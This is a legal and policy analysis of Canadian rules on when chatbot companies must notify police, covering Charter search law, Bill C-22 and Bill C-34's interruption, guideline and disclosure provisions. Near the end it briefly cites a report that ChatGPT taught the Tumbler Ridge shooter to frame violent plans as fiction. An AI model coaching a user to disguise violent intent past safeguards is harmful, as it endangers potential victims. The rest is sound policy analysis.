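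Even a successful Charter challenge might do little for a harmless user. Courts usually enforce section 8 by excluding evidence from a trial, as in *Buhay*, and sometimes they admit the evidence despite the violation, as in *Spencer* and *Duarte*. Someone whom police visited by mistake and never charged has no trial. That person could sue to have an entry removed from a police database, but lawsuits are slow and expensive. Rules on notice and deletion would protect such people better than the courts can.

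### What American courts have decided about abuse images

Defendants in the United States have argued for years that a narrow federal duty to report child sexual abuse images makes companies government agents. If so, they argue, the companies' scans would need warrants under the Fourth Amendment, the American counterpart of section 8 of the Charter.

Appeal courts have mostly rejected the argument. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the judges found that AOL scanned its customers' email for its own business reasons, and that the legal duty to report the results did not turn the scanning into a government search. Their reasoning depended on AOL's freedom not to scan, so it would not support a law that made scanning compulsory.

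The government has had more trouble in court over what happens after the scan. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email. The national clearinghouse for such reports then opened the email and three other attachments. The court treated the clearinghouse as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and held that it had carried out its own search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had looked at. Other American courts have disagreed with *Wilson* on this point.

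These cases give Canadian drafters a reason to require that an employee read a flagged conversation before it goes to police. They also suggest that an independent body set up to receive chatbot reports, as Van Dort and others have proposed, might count as part of the state. But the American results do not apply directly in Canada. American law has traditionally given less protection to information people hand to a company, an approach Canada's Supreme Court has declined to follow. Software that matches known illegal images is also unlikely to reveal anything innocent, whereas software that searches for signs of violence has to examine everything a user writes.

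### What Bill C-22 would change

*Bykovets* left some police forces unsure what they could do with information they did not request. Department of Justice Canada's *Proposed changes to laws on timely access to information* says there have since been "inconsistent approaches" to whether officers may receive such information and act on it. Bill C-22, the lawful access bill that Hannaford attacked in May, is meant to settle the question.

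Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), as amended by the House committee in June, officers would not need a warrant to receive and act on information if the person who lawfully held it gave it to them without being asked. They also would not need one if Canadian or foreign law required that person to provide it. The clause would therefore cover OpenAI's voluntary referrals, reports under a future Canadian duty, and reports that American law required the company to make.

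Bill C-22 would make a reporting duty easier to operate, but it would not create one. The clause begins "For greater certainty", which drafters usually use to confirm existing law rather than change it. A court could still decide that section 8 required more in a particular case, since an ordinary statute cannot override the Charter.

The bill's protection from lawsuits seems narrower. It covers people who voluntarily hand over information that an officer has asked for, but the separate clause on unrequested information does not repeat it. A company would apparently need to find immunity for its own referrals elsewhere, and the reporting statute would have to provide the safety Eby promised to companies that were "just following the law".

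After a report, officers might know only a username, an email address and an IP address. To make an internet provider name the customer, they currently need a general production order, the same kind of court order they would use to obtain emails or photographs. Bill C-22 would create an easier order for subscriber information, which includes names, addresses, account numbers and details of a customer's devices. A judge could grant it on reasonable suspicion alone. The bill as introduced would also let officers seize this information without an order if they met the conditions for one but an emergency left no time to see a judge.

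The Justice Department defends the lower standard by saying that identifying information is less private than messages. That is usually true, but less so after a chatbot report, because the police would already have some of the person's most private writing, and the name would connect it to someone they could visit. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, Geist (2026) objects that the order relies on the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law and reaches anyone who provides services to the public. Justice officials confirmed that this could include a daycare. Geist would limit the order to telecommunications companies and raise the standard to reasonable grounds to believe.

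The bill would do less to help police get the rest of a conversation from OpenAI. It would let police send court-authorized requests abroad, but the company could refuse them, and they could not cover what a user wrote. Officers who received one alarming passage and wanted to know whether it came from a novel would still need OpenAI's cooperation or the slower treaty process.

Bill C-22 is not yet law. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June, after a clause-by-clause committee review capped at 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Senators amended the bill, so it has gone back to the House, which must decide whether to accept their changes.

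One of those changes would require an annual report on how police use the new subscriber information orders. It survived in committee by a single vote (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). The report would cover only what police obtain through orders, so it would leave out users whom companies report on their own initiative.

Even if the House agreed this month, the police powers would start only some time after royal assent, the final step in making a bill law. The Justice Department gives the delay as one year, while a March bulletin by Fasken (2026) gives it as 180 days.

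### What the privacy commissioners have done

Canada's privacy commissioners have not opposed all reporting to police. Dufresne, the federal commissioner, has called for "appropriate thresholds", which is compatible with a narrow duty to report. He has not proposed such a duty, and only the courts could settle whether it complied with the Charter.

The commissioners have been tougher on OpenAI's own use of data. On 6 May 2026, Dufresne and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation under PIPEDA and similar provincial laws, as Mondaq recounts. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa highlights the federal finding that OpenAI did not obtain consent when it first collected personal information. The finding did not concern referrals to police, but it shows that regulators expect the California-based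 company to follow Canadian law and will not assume people have agreed to whatever it does with their information.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner, Michael Harvey (2026), argued in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* that personal information goes beyond information about people to include "what we're thinking about and want to share with someone". That fairly describes a chatbot conversation. As part of its work on the Tumbler Ridge case, his office asked OpenAI in February for its policies, its practices and the "specific interactions" between its products and Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

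The investigation may not explain why OpenAI didn't call the police, though most people would expect it to. Harvey's office says it is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, whether that use was appropriate, and whether the responses could influence behaviour. It has not said that it is examining OpenAI's decision not to call the police. The documents could still help explain that decision, since the order appears to cover policies and practices as well as the conversations.

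Harvey's office still did not have the material eight months after asking for it. A reporting law that relied on a commissioner to check companies' decisions would need short deadlines and a court that could hear objections quickly.

The conversations may become public before that case ends. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the release of the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT in the lawsuits against OpenAI. If the release includes the messages from before the June 2025 ban, lawyers will be able to test whether those messages met PIPEDA's conditions for a report. Harvey also wants OpenAI's internal policies, which are a separate matter, and the company is still fighting his order.

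## What does Canada's Bill C-34 say about notifying police?

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would not require a chatbot company to report anyone to the police. Instead, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) combines disclosure rules, official guidelines and automatic interruptions of dangerous conversations. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would write most of the details. The federal government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, and a House of Commons committee is still studying it.

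| Section | Effect | Could the Commission fine a company for ignoring it? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The Commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP | No |
| 51 | A chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, seriously hurt someone or self-harm, and direct the user to human help | Yes |
| 52 | Companies must take any further measures that regulations require in those situations | Yes |
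| 58 | Companies must disclose their criteria for notifying police, "if any", and how often they did so | Yes |
| 128 | The government must review the act and recommend whether to make notification compulsory | No, this binds the minister |

These rules would apply to chatbots that the public can reach over the internet and that are capable of simulating a lasting human-like relationship. Geist notes in *Everything All At Once* that the word "capable" extends the rules to every general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier sessions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The cabinet would set a minimum number of users and could add a smaller service that posed a significant risk of harm. A model that someone downloads and runs offline would not be covered, because the definition includes only systems that communicate over the internet.

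### What companies would have to disclose

Each chatbot company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan would describe how the company decides whether to tell the RCMP or another police force that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also state how many times the company notified police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances.

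Geist had asked for something very close to this. He writes that the government "resisted" pressure for mandatory reporting and chose transparency, with a later check on whether transparency is enough. The bill improves on the plan he gave senators in April, which referred only to police "demands", because Section 58 covers notifications that companies make on their own initiative. OpenAI's decision not to make one started the dispute.

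The words "if any", though, would let a company comply by stating that it has no criteria for calling the police. Companies also would not have to count the cases that their investigators examined and decided not to refer, so a decision like the one in June 2025 would not appear in the figures. The plan must name each police force but need not give the number of notifications each received, so Canadians might still not learn how many cases went to the RCMP. The Commission could fill these gaps by requiring other information by regulation.

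The public would see less than the Commission. Section 58(5) keeps the circumstances of notifications out of the published plan, along with any other information about them that could prejudice a current or future criminal investigation. Withholding this information is sensible while a case is live, but the rule on circumstances has no exception for old or anonymized cases, and it also applies to the Commission's annual reports. The Commission could learn that a company was repeatedly sending police teenagers' bad jokes and be unable to describe the problem publicly in any detail.

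Companies could also leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the public version. They have good reason to hide the exact signals their classifiers detect, but some may try to stretch this exception to cover the criteria themselves.

The plan would at least have to be accurate, because a company that makes a false or misleading statement to the Commission risks a fine. Section 58 requires the criteria and processes the company actually applies, so the plan would have to disclose if senior executives can overrule the investigators. The Commission could summon witnesses and demand internal documents to check. Of the bill's provisions, these powers best address Geist's complaint that companies enforce their policies inconsistently.

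### How low is the threshold in section 17?

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI's standard in June 2025 was "credible and imminent planning".

The bill's wording sets a very different standard, since it requires neither a plan nor any sign that violence is close. Reasonable suspicion is already a low standard in Canadian law, and here a reviewer would need to suspect only that a risk exists, not that a crime is coming. An account that OpenAI had closed for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities" would almost certainly meet that standard. So would many accounts belonging to people who are angry, ill or fascinated by murder, and based on the earlier arithmetic, most of these people would probably be harmless.

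Section 17 uses this phrase to describe the content that the guidelines must cover, not to set the threshold for calling the police. Parliament would leave the Commission, which does not exist yet, the difficult choice of when a company should notify the RCMP about such content. The Commission could choose every case, or only those in which violence seems imminent.

In making that choice, the Commission would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account and consult the RCMP. It would also have to consult the federal privacy commissioner, consider any recommendations and explain why it rejected any of them. This would give Dufresne a formal chance to say what threshold he considers appropriate.

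The guidelines must also cover what information a company should send and how. That would let the Commission recommend a short first report containing the alarming passage and enough context to understand it, after which police would need a warrant to get the rest of the conversation. The bill does not say how long police may keep a mistaken report or whether anyone must eventually tell the user. Social media companies that notify a user about action on a flagged post must not reveal a police report, but the bill neither forbids nor requires chatbot companies to reveal one.

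A company that followed the guidelines might even violate PIPEDA. Because a guideline doesn't legally require a report, the company would have to rely on the statute's exceptions for emergencies and suspected offences. If the Commission recommended reports on mere suspicion of a risk, some reports might not fit either exception. The bill doesn't state that a report made in good faith under the guidelines is lawful, or say whether the company is then protected from lawsuits. Parliament could solve the problem by adding both provisions.

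### Can a chatbot interrupt users without monitoring them?

Geist calls section 51 "the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available then and let the user interact with a human.

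Under section 51, the chatbot would direct the user to crisis services. It might display a phone number or offer to connect the user with a counsellor, but the user could ignore it, and nobody would receive a transcript. The text doesn't support the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' claim that companies would have to refer such conversations to crisis services. Hannaford (2026) makes this claim in the group's August report on the bill, and asks whether these services might include the RCMP. The group's June article in the Epoch Times makes the same claim about referrals.

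Hannaford makes a stronger argument when he says that a system cannot find these conversations without scrutinizing all of them. Section 12 offers little protection against the detection that section 51 needs. Under section 12, nothing in the act requires a company to search its service proactively for "harmful content", but the bill limits that term to seven categories, including terrorist content, content that incites violence and content that sexually victimizes a child. Someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to die has not produced any of these, and someone who confides that he wants to kill his boss usually hasn't either, because content incites violence only if it could lead a person to commit a dangerous act.

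How much this matters depends on what happens after detection. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it. It could detect when a user expresses an intention to kill and display a crisis line, without flagging the account, storing a record or alerting an employee. That would be much less intrusive than what OpenAI already does.

Other parts of the bill make such a light version unlikely. Companies would have to keep the records needed to determine whether they were complying, and assess in their digital safety plans how well their measures work. A company can't tell how often its software misses a threat unless someone checks some of the conversations the software let through. Inspectors could demand any information they considered necessary to verify compliance, and would need a warrant only to enter a place. A cautious company would probably store and reread more conversations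 to satisfy them.

Some of those conversations could end up with the Commission. The bill treats chats held by the Commission as confidential only if the company has agreed with the user to keep them confidential, and even then the Commission could disclose them if it decided that this was in the public interest. Companies could give users some protection by promising confidentiality in their terms of service, but it would be simpler for Parliament to make all chats confidential by default. Researchers accredited by the Commission could ask for company data, but the inventory they would choose from excludes the conversations.

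The bill protects messages between people much more strongly than conversations with chatbots. Section 11 exempts the private messaging features of social media services from the bill's duties, as the lapsed Bill C-63 did, but does not exempt chatbots. If Bryant and the shooter discussed the attack in private messages on Discord, the bill would have required nothing of Discord, however explicit they were, while the same words typed to ChatGPT would have triggered an interruption. There is a case for treating the two differently, since a chatbot is a company's own product and replies to the user, but the user may feel that both conversations are equally private.

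The chatbot rules also lack a safeguard for users' expression. Three of the bill's other duties, on pornography, age limits and harmful content on social media, come with a statement that companies need not limit users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately. Sections 49 to 54, which contain the main chatbot duties, have no such statement. A company worried about fines might set its software to interrupt with a crisis message at the first mention of a knife, and a crime writer would have no provision to cite in objection. An unnecessary message does far less damage than a police visit, but people who see enough of them may stop reading them.

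### What the Commission could add by regulation

Section 52 may matter more than section 51. It would require companies to take any measures the Commission sets by regulation for cases where a user expresses one of these intentions. A company that broke the regulations could be fined.

On a literal reading, telling the police is a measure that addresses such a situation, so the Commission might be able to create a reporting duty without another vote in Parliament. A court would probably hesitate to read the section that way, because other parts of the bill suggest that the Commission lacks this power. Section 17 deals with notification through guidelines, using the word "should". Section 128 asks for a recommendation on whether to impose an obligation, which would make little sense if the Commission could already impose one.

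Still, the bill does not expressly prevent it, and the privacy safeguards are weaker here than for the guidelines. The Commission must consult the privacy commissioner before it issues guidelines on notifying police or makes regulations on several other subjects, such as age checks. For regulations under section 52, which are not on that list, the Commission and the commissioner would consult only as much as they considered appropriate. The Commission would have to publish a draft and let companies and other interested people comment, which would at least give opponents some warning.

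This gap looks like an oversight that a short amendment could close. Parliament could add section 52 to the list, or state that its regulations may not require a company to notify the police. The second change would fit better with the government's choice to leave a reporting duty for later.

### Would companies treat the guidelines as binding?

A company could legally ignore the guidelines. The Commission may fine companies for contravening the act, its regulations or an order, but not for contravening the guidelines. It can issue a compliance order only when it has reasonable grounds to believe a company has contravened the act itself.

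Companies would still have strong reasons to follow the guidelines. They would have to publish their own criteria, which anyone could compare with the guidelines. If a company ignored the guidelines and one of its users killed someone, the victims' lawyers would cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Companies would also have a reason to show that voluntary notification works, because a statutory duty could follow the review.

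A settlement could make the guidelines on notifying the RCMP binding on a company. A company that the Commission suspects of breaking section 51 may avoid a penalty notice by signing an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. The Commission may attach any conditions it considers appropriate, which could include following the guidelines. Breaking an undertaking is both a violation and an offence. The Commission could not force a company to sign, but one facing a large fine might agree to.

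For a violation, the Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. According to Geist, the 3% cap is half of what Bill C-63 proposed. For an offence, such as disobeying one of the Commission's orders, a court could impose a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Hannaford argues that such penalties, combined with unclear obligations, will push AI companies to "retain more, monitor more, disclose more". The bill's text supports the claim about monitoring and, because of the record-keeping rules, much of the claim about retention. It gives less support to the claim about disclosure, because a company can be fined for failing to interrupt a dangerous conversation but not for failing to call the police. A company can also escape liability by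 showing that it exercised due diligence, so missing a single conversation would not necessarily lead to a penalty.

The bill requires companies to disclose their criteria for police referrals, "if any," so a company with no criteria can say so. Contrary to another of Hannaford's claims, this doesn't require large-scale monitoring. The Justice Centre's own Epoch Times article mentions the "if any" condition, but the August report leaves it out.

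Geist makes the arrangement sound more neutral than it is. He describes it as disclosure now and a decision on compulsion later, but his first analysis of the bill doesn't discuss the section 17 guidelines. Guidelines from a regulator with these powers would go beyond transparency by giving companies an official view of when they should report users. If most companies complied, the effect on privacy could be nearly the same as that of a legal duty. If a company reported users because the regulator recommended it, its reports would also look less voluntary than OpenAI's do today, which might matter to a judge applying section 8.

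If the bill had been in force in June 2025, any OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police could have pointed to the guidelines as an official standard, and leaders who disagreed would have had to explain why they did not apply. But the leaders could still have refused without risking a fine. The bill would let employees complain confidentially to the Commission about how a company meets its duties. Notifying police would not be one of those duties, so a complaint about a rejected referral might not qualify.

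Whether section 51 would have interrupted Van Rootselaar depends on the words in the chats. A plain threat would have triggered it, but a violent scenario might not have. If ChatGPT later taught the shooter to present violence as fiction, as Mother Jones reported, the rules on what a chatbot may say would be more relevant. Sections 49 and 53 would require companies to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or encourages acts that could kill. These sections would partly provide the regulation of AI itself that Bélisle-Pipon wanted in March, but companies would assess their own measures and would not need an independent audit before releasing a model.

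### The Charter Statement and the committee hearings

The justice minister must publish a Charter Statement for every government bill, explaining which rights it may affect and how the government might justify any limits. Department of Justice Canada's statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House on 19 October, more than four months after the bill. It lists section 8 of the Charter among the main rights at stake and says a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. It also says it is not a legal opinion, so it does not settle whether the chatbot rules would survive a challenge.

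The government can most easily defend section 51 by saying that the state receives nothing when a chatbot directs someone to a helpline. That defence weakens if the Commission demands chat records to check compliance, or if its guidelines lead companies to pass on what the software detects. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, criticizes the statement for a different reason, saying that it cites no evidence, case law or foreign comparisons in defending the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

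That ban has dominated the debate. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the House spent three days on the bill in October and sent it to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. His account of the debate is about the ban, age checks and the number of decisions the bill postpones.

Matt Hatfield, executive director of the digital rights group OpenMedia, testified on 17 November. None of the three changes he requested was about the police, but one would directly affect the guidelines. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* explains that the group wants companies to assess whether their safety measures are proportionate in their effects on privacy and expression. The Commission would have to do the same, with written reasons, whenever it reviewed a plan, made an order or published guidance.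 If MPs adopted this change, the Commission would have to explain publicly why the benefit of any threshold it chose for calling the RCMP justified the intrusion. Hatfield also wants MPs from all parties to vet the commissioners, whom the cabinet would appoint.

Geist appeared on 1 December. His opening remarks, published in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), focused on the under-16 ban, the bill's uncertainty and online hate. He did not list police notification among his concerns, presumably because the government had largely adopted his position on it. His complaint about uncertainty still applies to police notification. He counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission.

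Marc Miller, the culture minister, had testified earlier that day. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that he mentioned Tumbler Ridge as an example of people "taking it out on others" while defending minimum standards for online platforms against hate. He was not discussing when a chatbot company should call the police. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported in June that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details.

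As of 5 December, the bill is still in committee. MPs will consider amendments after they finish hearing witnesses, and the bill then needs a final House vote before it goes to the Senate. British Columbia still wants a national reporting threshold, so an MP could propose turning section 17 into a duty.

### When the government would reconsider a duty

Even without changes, the guidelines will take a long time to arrive. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to provide guidance. If Parliament passed the bill early in 2027, companies might not see an official threshold until 2028. The cabinet would also decide when each part of the act took effect.

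The minister must begin the later review within three years of section 128 taking effect, and then repeat it every five years. Geist describes it as a five-year review, but that interval applies only after the first one. The minister must publish a report within a year of completing each review. On that schedule, a recommendation on compulsory notification might not reach Parliament until 2030 or 2031, although Parliament could impose a duty sooner.

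The terms of the review favour a reporting duty. The minister must consult the RCMP and analyse in the report how effective companies' measures are at getting dangerous content to the police. The minister need not count mistaken reports, look at what happened to the people involved or ask whether users had stopped confiding in chatbots. The minister also need not consult the privacy commissioner, as the Commission must before it issues the guidelines. A minister could therefore follow section 128 exactly and recommend a reporting duty without finding out how many harmless people companies had already reported.
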